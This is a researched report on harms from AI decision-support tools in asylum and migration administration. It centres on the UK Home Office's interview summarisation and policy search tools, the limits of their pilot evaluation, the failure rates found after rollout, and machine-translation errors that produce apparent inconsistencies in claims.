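# Harms from AI that informs but does not make decisions in public administration and migration

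## How officials decide a case and where AI comes in

Governments often use artificial intelligence to inform officials rather than to replace them. A program may translate a statement, summarize an interview, estimate where a person comes from, score a case for risk or suggest what to do with it. An official then uses the output and formally makes the decision. Such programs are called decision-support systems. Public bodies in Europe and North America use them in asylum, visa processing, immigration enforcement, welfare and social care.

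The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the system's output has any effect. The term covers very different amounts of control, from an official who has to start from a risk score to one who only glances at it. Forster (2022), in *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era*, uses a finer scale from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. At one end, the decision follows automatically from the program's output. Further along, officials must take the output into account, which narrows their choice. At the other end, the output only informs them. Human involvement also matters legally, because data protection law reserves extra rights for people subject to "solely automated" decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement.

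### One asylum claim from start to finish

Several people handle an asylum claim, and the process produces a lot of text, so software can be used at many points. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion for the digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group, describes four stages in the British procedure.

The process begins with registration. Staff of the Home Office, the interior ministry, take biometric data, ask for documents and hold a short screening interview about why the applicant cannot go home and whom they fear. An AI tool may translate the answers or infer a fact that the applicant cannot document. For example, Forster reports that Germany's migration office has piloted face and dialect recognition to help check identity. Registration is also a natural point for triage, which means sorting cases into groups that are handled at different speeds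 or with different levels of scrutiny. In 2020 the consultancy Deloitte suggested to the European Commission that software might read applicants' small gestures and emotions to help caseworkers identify vulnerable applicants.

Next comes the substantive interview, where the applicant has to set out the whole claim in a language they understand. The Home Office usually records and transcribes it, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Speech-recognition software is gradually being introduced to do the transcription, so what people later read depends on how the software transcribed the applicant's words.

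A caseworker then decides the case. This may not be the person who held the interview, in which case they know the applicant mainly from the file. The caseworker compares the interview transcript with country information, which the Home Office publishes as notes on the risks in particular countries, and works out which facts matter, whether to believe them and what would happen if the applicant were returned. A large language model, an AI model that generates text, can do the summarising and searching this involves, and the Home Office has built tools for both. Elsewhere in government, a program may also score the case or recommend a result at this stage. Staff may also use AI tools on their own initiative. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the British borders inspector, found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.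 Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with it.

The caseworker gives the decision in writing. An applicant who is refused can usually appeal to a judge in the First-tier Tribunal, with a further right of appeal after that. By then the record includes the screening answers, the transcript and the refusal letter, along with any mistakes made in them months earlier.

### Why small errors matter here

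Refugees seldom carry evidence for their claims. According to the United Nations refugee agency's handbook, quoted by the Upper Tribunal (2026) in a ruling on an Afghan man's claim, people in flight arrive with "the barest necessities", often without personal papers. They may have had no time to collect evidence, or may endanger relatives by asking for it, and a threat made in person leaves no document. English courts therefore do not insist on corroboration. In *MAH Egypt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), the Court of Appeal overturned the decision of a tribunal that had in substance demanded it, and held that the man's claim to refugee status must succeed.

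The remaining evidence is the applicant's own account. Much depends on "what they say and how they say it" (Sweeney, *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law*). Officials judge whether they can believe the account, a process called credibility assessment. Under the Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023), which British caseworkers must follow, they check whether the account is sufficiently detailed, internally consistent, consistent with country information and other evidence, and plausible. They do not take demeanour into account. None of these criteria is a necessary condition, and caseworkers must allow for age, schooling, shame, trauma and the ordinary failings of memory.

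These tests are sensible, but they also give small errors serious consequences. Suppose an applicant mentions at registration that soldiers arrested her brother, and a faulty summary of her later interview records that soldiers arrested her. The file then contains an inconsistency on a central fact. No police record exists to settle it, and a caseworker who trusts the summary has good reason to doubt everything else the applicant said.

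For claims made since 28 June 2022, British law applies two standards of proof. A caseworker first decides, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), whether the applicant has a characteristic such as a religion or political opinion that could cause them to fear persecution, and whether they do fear it. The caseworker then considers whether the applicant would face persecution on return, for which a "reasonable likelihood" is enough. The Upper Tribunal puts that as low as a one in ten chance. Other countries have long used similar thresholds. The Refugee Law Reader, a collection of legal materials, lists a 1989 Australian ruling under which a "real chance" of persecution can be below 50 percent.

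A low threshold changes which evidence counts. The English courts sort evidence into four grades: what the decision-maker is certain of, what is probably true, what deserves some credence without being probable, and what deserves none. An ordinary civil court disregards the third grade once it has settled the facts. An asylum caseworker must consider it, and the Upper Tribunal confirmed in August 2026 that this still applies under the newer law, even at the first stage. A tidy summary is likely to leave out this kind of half-supported detail, such as the rumour of a warrant or the neighbour who disappeared.

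Wrongly refusing an asylum claim can lead to refoulement, the return of a person to a country where they face persecution or serious harm, which international law forbids. An appeal is little help to someone already imprisoned in the country they fled. A welfare benefit claim is usually easier to decide, and mistakes are easier to correct. The official can often check earnings, rent or household size against records that someone else keeps, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities throughout, and a successful appeal can restore payments. Wrongly stopping a family's income still does grave damage, some of it permanent, but the money owed can be paid later.

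### Four routes to harm

Tools that leave the decision to a person can still change it, in ways that call for different remedies.

The summary of the arrested brother is an example of altered evidence, where the official may reason well from a record that is wrong. Translation, transcription, summarising and inference can all alter evidence, and invention is the most obvious form of alteration. Lawyers for the Open Rights Group point to research in which language models neglected the middle of long texts, handled ambiguity badly and missed what a narrator implied. A survivor of sexual violence may well imply the central part of their story rather than state it.

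A tool can do harm before anyone has weighed any evidence, by selecting which cases get more scrutiny. If a program sends one application to a quick check and a similar one to a specialist unit, the second applicant faces more questions and a longer wait. Officials are also more likely to find a discrepancy in the second application because they are looking for one, which can then make the sorting seem justified. All of this can happen even if neither file contains false information.

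AI can influence an official's judgement directly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for contrary evidence, because a machine produced it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes. Researchers have tested officials for both. The difference matters for supervision because a manager worried about automation bias might count overrides, the cases where officials depart from the system's recommendation, and be reassured by a high number. Under selective adherence, officials could override the system often and still favour the same sort of applicant each time.

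The last route is the loss of the chance to contest. Applicants in Britain do not see the output of the Home Office's language models, and as far as the Open Rights Group's lawyers understand, nobody tells them that a model will be used. They or their representatives can obtain the transcript and recording of the interview, so a careful lawyer can catch a refusal letter that misstates it. Omissions are harder to catch. If the caseworker never read a passage because the summary left it out, the letter may not mention it, but the letter could look the same if the caseworker had considered the passage and found it unimportant.

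### How officials do without the tools

Whether any of this counts against a tool depends on how well officials decide without it. The Home Office samples its own decisions for quality, and Tuckett publishes results for the twelve months to October 2025, covering 3,040 decisions. Assessors found 54 per cent satisfactory. Another 40 per cent contained significant or worse errors, though the outcome seemed right. The remaining 6 per cent, 186 decisions, received the lowest grade, which is for outcomes that are probably wrong and for serious failures in areas such as safeguarding. The Home Office's own analysis put the satisfactory share at 62 per cent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

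Officials also make mistakes in the applicant's favour. Senior caseworkers who checked 47 grants of asylum in August and September 2025 judged that 37 lacked the evidence to support a decision. The exercise was small, and missing evidence does not prove that the applicant was not a refugee. Working conditions help to explain both wrong grants and wrong refusals. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months. In the inspectors' survey, 84 per cent of caseworkers said senior managers put quantity first, and most found the two-hour target too short for a thorough interview.

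Officials also differ in how they decide similar cases. In the classic US study, *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), by TRAC, a research group that compiles court records, found that judges' denial rates in San Francisco still ranged from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent over six years. If clerks assign cases at random, the merits of the claims cannot explain so wide a spread.

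Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, think comparing judges' grant rates is misleading. Judges serve in different years and may get different kinds of case. A gap in grant rates also doesn't measure disagreement, since two judges who each grant half their claims might agree on every case or on none. Auerbach and Sobel took asylum applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts, and compared the judge first assigned to each case with a randomly chosen colleague who was sitting on the same day and so could have been assigned it. For 92,218 cases, they modelled how likely each of the two was to grant asylum, given facts such as nationality, language and year of filing. Because only one judge hears a case, nobody can observe agreement directly, and the data alone only narrow it to between 63 and 88 per cent. Their preferred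 estimate of 78 per cent assumes that the evidence missing from the database does as much to make judges agree as the recorded facts do.

This is the more careful way to measure, and it weakens the comparison to roulette, but the result is less reassuring than Auerbach and Sobel suggest. An agreement rate of 78 per cent means that a second judge would have reached a different result in more than one case in five, and agreement was lower in New York, which heard a third of the cases. Judges in a court that grants almost no claims would also agree often by chance. Two judges who each granted claims at random at Atlanta's rate of 1.7 per cent would agree about 97 per cent of the time. The study also counts as "not granted" the roughly 60 per cent of cases that ended with neither a grant nor a denial, because the applicant withdrew or abandoned the claim or it closed in some other way.

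There is a case for giving caseworkers AI tools. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people in the United Kingdom were waiting for a first decision on asylum, and waiting harms people with good claims. A caseworker with a 50-page transcript, a shelf of country notes and a daily target will miss things that a search program might find. Software could also give every official the same country information. *Possible, probable, plausible*, from Oxford's migration research centre COMPAS, argues for more consistent decisions while defending officials' discretion over strange and incomplete stories. But while two tired caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, a program that mistranslates a dialect word may do so for every applicant who uses that word.

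### A simple model of the errors

One can set the harm and the benefit against each other in a line of arithmetic:

*wrong outcomes added = cases × share of outputs wrong × share of those errors that are material × share not caught − human errors the tool prevents*

A material error is one that could change the decision if nobody corrects it. A wrong date of arrest may be material, while a misspelt street name usually is not. In an invented example with 10,000 cases, 10 per cent of outputs contain errors, 20 per cent of those errors are material, and half of the material errors are not caught. That gives 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 100 people with a wrong outcome before the subtraction. The figure is on the high side, because a material error does not always change the decision.

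The number of wrong decisions a tool prevents, which the formula subtracts, may be large. If officials alone got 6 per cent of outcomes wrong, roughly the share given the bottom grade in the British sample, they would make 600 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases. A tool that added 100 wrong decisions would cause no net increase if it prevented one in six of those 600. A tool might achieve that, but somebody has to measure it, and an accuracy figure for the tool's output supplies only one term of the formula.

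The share of errors that officials miss is the figure most open to doubt. If they miss nine material errors in ten instead of five, the estimate of 100 rises to 180. A summary saves time mainly because the official doesn't have to read the full transcript, which is where the error would show. Officials might use the saved hour to check the passages that matter, or managers might raise their case targets. Showing the summary to the applicant would also reduce the share of missed errors, since only she is certain to know whose arrest it was.

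The formula also combines different kinds of error into one total. A tool that prevented 100 wrong grants and caused 100 wrong refusals would score zero, and the errors could fall mostly on speakers of one language without changing the total. The formula captures almost none of the effect of selecting applications for scrutiny, because a risk score can be accurate on average and still put one nationality's applications in the slow queue. That effect should be measured by how differently officials treat people whose cases are otherwise the same.

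## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office uses two programs built on a large language model in its asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of an applicant's substantive interview into a short summary for the caseworker. Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot. A caseworker might ask how the Iranian authorities treat converts to Christianity, and the program finds and summarises the relevant passages in the Home Office's country notes and in its responses to individual requests for country information. Both programs write new text, so they can omit a fact or change its meaning.

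The Home Office has said publicly only that the tools use a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, released in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, identifies the model as GPT-4o. OpenAI launched that model in 2024, and the Home Office accesses it through Microsoft's cloud. In 2025, Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* referred less specifically to a "GPT-4-based model", so the version that officials tested may not be the one they use now.

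The search tool reached all caseworkers by July 2025, but they were slow to take it up. When Tuckett's inspectors surveyed 252 caseworkers that summer, 95 had used the search tool and 142 had used no AI tool. Managers blamed a clash with the launch of Copilot, which caseworkers may not use for interviews or decisions. The Home Office planned to introduce the summaries in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). They started on 27 April, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible.

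### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had each tool with colleagues who did not. Officials chose units based on availability, and these units may not resemble the rest.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
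| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

In the summarisation pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They judged 9 per cent to be inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them, and those cases went ahead as usual. Caseworkers who received the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than the comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. Caseworkers said the summary refreshed their memory and pointed them to the basis of the claim. Some saved very little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically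 simple.

After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered the survey. Only six of 45 answered after the second, so the evaluators excluded those responses. The much-quoted finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries therefore represents about six of the 26 first-phase respondents. Of the same 26, 77 per cent said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information.

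The search tool saved users about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while writing the decision. Users reported that 82 per cent of their queries produced enough information and references. Only about two of the 39 survey respondents lacked confidence in the tool's accuracy. The Home Office also requires caseworkers to open the full country document, which gives them a chance to notice a bad answer.

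Assessors measured the quality of decisions by reviewing a sample made with and without the summaries in Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework. They upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups and traced none of the failures to the tool. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decision. The Home Office wrote in its key findings that the tools "did not appear" to affect quality, but in its conclusion it stated without qualification that the summarisation tool had no impact.

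### How large an effect the pilots could detect

The pilots cannot support the conclusion as worded, because specialists had already removed the worst summaries. The comparison shows how caseworkers did with the 91 per cent that an expert had approved, but caseworkers now receive summaries without any prior approval.

The comparison was also too small to reveal any but a very large effect. Suppose someone wanted to know whether the summaries changed the share of applicants who received asylum. Two groups of cases will differ somewhat by luck, and the usual formula for the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is

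*2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here p is the grant rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two groups. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. With a grant rate of 50 per cent and the pilot's 334 and 95 cases, the calculation is

*2.8 × √[0.25 × (1/334 + 1/95)] = 2.8 × 0.058 = 0.16*

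The pilot of the AI summary tool could reliably detect a change in the share of applicants granted asylum only if the change was about 16 percentage points or more. If half of applicants would have received asylum without the tool, the share would have had to fall to about 34 per cent or rise to about 66 per cent. The actual grant rate in 2025 was about 41 per cent, based on figures in AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice*, which come from a database of national asylum systems. Using 41 per cent instead of 50 still gives a minimum detectable change of about 16 points.

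Even a bad tool would probably change the grant rate by much less than sixteen points. If the specialists had left the faulty 9 per cent of summaries in the pilot, and every one had turned a grant into a refusal, the grant rate would have dropped by nine points. A study of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting that drop.

The Home Office based its finding on assessors' scores rather than on grant rates, but this does not make the finding reliable. It does not say how many cases the assessors reviewed. Even if they reviewed all 429, the calculation gives much the same result for the share of decisions they rate satisfactory, because that share is also close to half. If the test was whether the outcome was right, and about 6 per cent of outcomes are wrong without the tool, wrong outcomes would have had to rise to roughly 16 per cent to be detected.

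The real limits are probably worse than these. The comparison cases came from 15 caseworkers in each phase, and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 95 cases carry less information than 95 independent ones would. Wrong grants and wrong refusals would also cancel out in the grant rate. The scores themselves are not very reliable. Technical specialists vetted the pilot summaries, and Tuckett reports that senior caseworkers who checked the specialists' work on decisions rated only 38 per cent of it satisfactory.

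By the same formula, the Home Office would need nearly 1,600 cases in each group to detect a change of five percentage points, and about 9,800 to detect a change of two. In 2025 it decided the claims of 135,151 people, including dependants, so a change of two points would correspond to about 2,700 people. The Home Office could have run a study large enough to detect this by giving the tool to half of its units first and comparing them with the rest for a few months. It recommended a larger evaluation after deployment, and acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups.

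Appeals would offer a slower check. According to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*, the grant rate for claims made between 2007 and 2020 was on average 21 percentage points higher after appeals and reconsiderations than at the first decision. Changed circumstances explain some of that gap, but if a tool led to more bad refusals, the number of successful appeals should also rise. The Home Office has been poorly equipped to detect such a rise. Tuckett found that, after changing its casework system, the department could no longer give decision-making units data on the outcomes of their appeals. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

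### Checks since the rollout

A week before the summaries went into general use, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates in the asylum tools by citing the pilot's figure of 9 per cent. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes newer figures from a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, published on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22 per cent. If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate probably lies between 17 and 28 per cent.

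Summaries that fail the first review, or that a reviewer flags, go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had been through it failed. Since only 45 had failed the first review, at least 11 of the 56 must have been flagged. Another 19 summaries neither passed nor failed the first review, and flagged summaries may account for these. If the second review is final, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15 per cent, with a plausible range of about 10 to 20. According to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from the legal news service EIN, the Open Rights Group reports both the first-review rate and this one, and notes that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear. The second review cleared 26 of the 56, so either the first reviewers were cautious or specialists disagree about what makes a summary good enough.

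According to the September reply, specialists score each summary on five criteria. A summary fails if they consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. A separate criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A specialist could decide that a summary is useless for orientation because it leaves out the applicant's arrest, so Illingworth goes slightly too far in concluding that omissions do not count. However, a summary could omit the one detail that makes a claim credible, describe the rest faithfully, and still pass as a useful introduction to the case.

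This makes the new rates hard to compare with the pilot's. In 2024 the specialists withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information, so a summary could be withdrawn for an omission alone. The Open Rights Group calls the new rates of 22 and 15 per cent "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9 per cent, but they come from a different test, and the margin of error for the 15 per cent rate extends nearly to 9 per cent. The safer conclusion is that the summaries have shown no sign of improvement since the pilot, and that caseworkers now see summaries that specialists would previously have withdrawn.

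The campaigners stress how few summaries the specialists checked, which Open Rights Group puts at 0.3 per cent of those generated between April and July. This percentage assumes 70,000 cases, four times a monthly average of 17,515, which is probably too high. The summaries became available only at the end of April, and a case the Home Office handles in a given month may not reach the stage where an interview is summarised. In 2025 the Home Office decided the claims of about 11,300 people a month. The number of summaries may have been nearer 25,000 than 70,000. The Home Office could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number.

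A random sample of 203 summaries gives almost the same margin of error for the overall failure rate whether it comes from 25,000 summaries or 70,000. How the specialists chose the 203 matters more, and this is not clear from the published figures. The small sample also limits what they can learn about particular groups. If one applicant in twenty speaks Tigrinya, a random sample of 203 would include about ten Tigrinya interviews. The specialists could find a failure rate of 50 per cent among them and still not be sure that it was due to more than chance.

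Estimating the number of wrong decisions from a failure rate also requires the share of errors that are material and the share that caseworkers miss. The Home Office has published neither. The closest evidence on missed errors comes from an inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries, which received seven reports in four months. Even with 20,000 summaries, a failure rate of 15 per cent would mean 3,000 poor ones. Caseworkers may not have noticed them, or may have noticed and used the transcript instead without reporting the problem, which would be better for applicants. Illingworth rightly treats the seven reports as evidence of how caseworkers use the inbox, not of how good the summaries are.

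The search tool gets less scrutiny. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. EIN reports that by August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over. An error in the tool's answers can spread further than an error in an interview summary, because many caseworkers will ask similar questions about the same country. Open Rights Group says the country notes are themselves summaries and go out of date, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". However, a caseworker can follow the link and compare the answer with the note, a check that the summarisation tool did not allow in its pilot.

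### Reading everything in less time

Ministers have answered most of these concerns in the same way. When asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that the tool keeps a human in the loop, that nobody can use it to decide a claim, and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. He gave the same reply, word for word, to a question about how the department monitors the early use of both tools. Neither reply describes a step that would stop a bad summary from reaching a caseworker, and both rely on the caseworker also reading the transcript.

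If so, it is odd that the tool saves so much reading time. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, means that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. The saved minutes came from time spent reviewing the transcript. For Illingworth, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

There may be a more innocent explanation for the time saved. A caseworker who has read a transcript in full and put the case aside for some weeks could use the summary instead of rereading the transcript. The Home Office designed the tool partly for such "(re)familiarisation". A caseworker who reads the summary first can also read the full transcript faster without skipping anything. Both uses would save time safely if the summary is right. However, even a careful caseworker returning to a case may trust the summary over a fading memory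 of the transcript.

The pilot data don't show which explanation is right, because caseworkers reported their own times and nobody recorded what they read. The Home Office could find out fairly cheaply. Its software could log which pages of a transcript a caseworker opened and for how long. Researchers could also take old cases, remove an important fact from the summary but leave it in the transcript, and see how many caseworkers mention it in a trial decision. The pilot's interviews with caseworkers are a poor substitute because people often cannot tell what has influenced them. The Home Office supports its finding on this point by noting that the summary replaces no stage in the process, but that describes the design of the process, not how caseworkers use the summary.

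Existing quality checks don't cover this problem. Assessors who review a decision ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted, but Illingworth points out that they do not check the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for parliamentarians, add that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the tools' output against the original. A duty to read all the evidence does not fill the same role, because reading 50 pages to understand a claim is a different task from checking twenty sentences against those pages, and the checking is slow without references.

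Time pressure makes this worse. Of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey, 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and only about a quarter regularly met them. Managers had just raised the targets in July 2025. A caseworker who is behind and has a fluent summary has an obvious reason to skim the rest. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* also argues that officers put the evidence in order and become confident of a decision by writing a summary. On this view, something is lost even when the AI summary is accurate. The argument is plausible and applies best to complicated claims. On a simple claim with one clear question, a caseworker may lose little by starting from somebody else's notes. Nobody has tested either point on British caseworkers.

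### What applicants and the public can find out

Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but not the summary, which they never see. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claim. The Home Office also did not tell the people whose interviews it summarised in the pilot. EIN reports that barristers advising the Open Rights Group think aspects of this use of AI are probably unlawful, especially the failure to inform applicants.

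Caseworkers write their own notes after reading the evidence, but they do not write the AI summary and may read it before anything else. This is a reason to show applicants the summary, though an official might object that caseworkers' notes are private too and that applicants can challenge the decision letter, which is what affects them. Showing applicants the summary would take some time, and lawyers would no doubt dispute details that make no difference. But applicants could say which errors and omissions mattered, which would give the Home Office a measurement it lacks.

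The wider public has had to learn about the tools from parliamentary questions and disclosure requests. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the standing instructions for what the model should include in a summary. In April 2026 a junior minister could not confirm whether the department would publish its data protection assessments (Tapp, 2026, *Asylum*), and it has since released them only in redacted form. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts and the prosecution service have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office said that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

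Some of this secrecy has legal backing. In June 2026 the information regulator considered a request for material on the evaluation of the pilots. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), allowed the department to withhold the material because it concerned the formulation of policy and included information that others had provided in confidence. The decision covers only what the department must disclose under freedom of information law, so the department could still disclose more. Figures such as the size of the quality sample would be unlikely to reveal information given in confidence.

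No outside body has examined the summaries in live use. Tuckett sent the asylum inspection report to the Home Secretary in March 2026, before the rollout, and found that the use of AI was still at an early stage. The Home Office has declined to commission an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a reason to audit them early, while a fault has affected fewer people and is easier to correct. The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and ask the borders inspector to investigate them.

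Public criticism has since widened. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), another Open Rights Group report, published on 27 October, covers the two tools along with many others across the immigration system, including software that estimates age and a program that prioritises cases. In mid-November, the Big Issue article *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) repeated the complaint that the public does not know how the Home Office uses AI.

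### Slower decisions after the rollout

The main argument for the tools is speed. But according to an Open Rights Group analysis of Home Office data, reported by EIN, the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer.

These figures do not show that the summaries slowed caseworkers down. All caseworkers received the tool at about the same time, so there is no group without it to compare them with, and much else had changed. The Home Office had fewer cases to decide, as Tuckett records a fall in undecided cases from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025 and below 50,000 the following month. The remaining claims may also have been harder, and deciding a case that has waited a year since the interview raises the average wait. Staff turnover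 was also severe, with 882 caseworkers leaving between April 2024 and May 2025. The Home Office had also begun a programme to improve the quality of decisions, which could reasonably make them slower.

The figures do not support ministers either. Even a large increase in speed would be hard to detect in a year when decisions fell by two-fifths, but the pilot results did not suggest a large effect. If each of the 135,151 people who received a decision in 2025 had needed a separate interview and summary, which overstates the number, the tool would have saved about 52,000 hours at 23 minutes each. That is the annual work of about 32 caseworkers at 1,600 hours each. The Home Office employs around 2,000, judging by its attrition figures. Adding the 37 minutes saved by the search tool brings the total to about 84 caseworkers, or 4 per cent of the workforce. Retaining fewer than one in ten of the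 caseworkers who left in that period would have achieved the same gain.

The time saved would still be worthwhile if the tools did not reduce accuracy. The Home Office has not established this, and says that it needs a larger sample and the full costs of deployment to judge value for money. An appeal against a faulty refusal takes far more than 23 minutes, so even a small rise in faulty refusals could cancel out the saving. If the tools help caseworkers find evidence they would otherwise miss, they could slightly reduce faulty refusals and save more time.

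### What a newer model would change

GPT-4o is old for a language model, and a current one would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as confusing an applicant with her brother or omitting a passage from the middle of a long transcript. The Home Office could test this by redoing the 203 checked summaries with a newer model and having specialists mark both versions without knowing which model wrote which. It would have to repeat the test after every change. Open Rights Group points out that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces the models on its platform, so the tool's behaviour may change even though, as the Home Office says, it does not learn from its users.

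Omissions are harder to eliminate than errors. Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and found that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. That was a small test of a different task, but there is reason to expect something similar with interview summaries. A summary has to leave out most of the interview, and which details matter may depend on information outside the transcript. For example, an applicant may mention in passing that his uncle ran a printing shop, which looks trivial until the caseworker reads in a country note that the police have been arresting printers. A better model with access to the country notes might make the connection. It would do so less reliably where the notes are thin or out of date, and applicants from those places most need a caseworker who reads closely.

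A newer model cannot recover testimony that an interpreter failed to translate or an interviewer failed to ask for. It may also lead caseworkers to check summaries less carefully, because someone who has seen two hundred good summaries has less reason to doubt the next one. The number of errors could still fall, but caseworkers would probably catch a smaller share of them.

Some of the most useful improvements do not depend on the model. The program could attach a page reference to every sentence of a summary, so that a caseworker could check it in seconds. It could list the parts of the interview it left out. The Home Office could also change its marking form so that omitting an important fact is enough to fail a summary, as it was in the pilot.

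## Translation errors that become contradictions in an asylum claim

Caseworkers can check an AI summary against the transcript, but a translation is harder to check because they usually do not know the original language.

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking Afghan woman who may have lost her US asylum claim because of a translation error. She said in her first interviews that she had lived through a particular event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people with her. A judge treated the difference as a reason to refuse her claim. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator who specialises in Afghan languages, reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the written statement.

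The whole account comes from Mirkhail. Rest of World does not name the applicant, the court or the tool, and does not quote the ruling, so nobody outside the case can check whether the judge had other reasons. It is also unclear who ran the tool. It could have been a friend, a charity, a contractor or a government office. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, a statement from the translators' network that Mirkhail works with, mentions at least one Afghan refused "in the past year". If that is the same case, the date is hard to reconcile with 2020. The account is still worth taking seriously because Mirkhail read the documents and understands the language.

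The larger figures in circulation rest on weaker evidence. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) reports a translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. In the Rest of World article, Muhammed Yaseen of Respond's Afghan team forecasts that 40 per cent of decisions would be wrong if people relied on machines. These may be one man's guess, reported in two ways. Translators for a crisis network also see a disproportionate number of cases that have already gone wrong.

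### From one word to a refusal

Suppose an applicant's story includes the sentence "I hid in the house for two days." She tells it at least twice, once in an interview and once in a written statement. In the interview she speaks Pashto, an interpreter says the sentence in English, and a typist or a speech-recognition program writes down the English. For the written statement she may dictate in Pashto to a phone, which transcribes her words, and a second program translates the text into English. Pashto verb endings show who is acting. If the phone transcribes the ending wrongly, the translation program receives a grammatical sentence about several people and translates it correctly.

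Both versions then enter the file as the applicant's own words. Months later an official compares them and finds that she hid alone in one version and with other people in the second. The official can ask her about this, but she may not understand the question, since she said the same thing both times. If she can't explain the difference, the natural conclusion is that she invented the story and forgot part of it. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 allows a judge to find an applicant not credible because of an inconsistency that does not go to the heart of the claim, and doubt about one detail can then spread to the rest of her story.

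The official misses the error because "we hid in the house" reads as naturally as "I hid in the house". People who can't read the source tend to judge a translation by how well it reads. In a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), clumsy wording damaged users' trust much more than wrong meaning did. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites later research in which users judged a translation's overall quality by its fluency. When older tools produced garbled text, readers could at least see that something was wrong.

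Fluent errors also tend to occur in unusual words. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), in which experts checked translations of the ancient physician Galen, found that the general sense usually survived but critical errors clustered around rare technical terms. Ancient medical texts differ greatly from asylum interviews, but Yaseen describes a similar pattern in Dari. The tools he tried could not translate some dialect words for relatives, or military ranks. An official will compare details such as whether the Taliban threatened a man's cousin or his brother-in-law, and whether he was a sergeant or a colonel.

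### How small errors add up

Suppose an official compares 30 details between two accounts, such as dates, places and who was present, and that translation distorts each detail 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 survive is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, so

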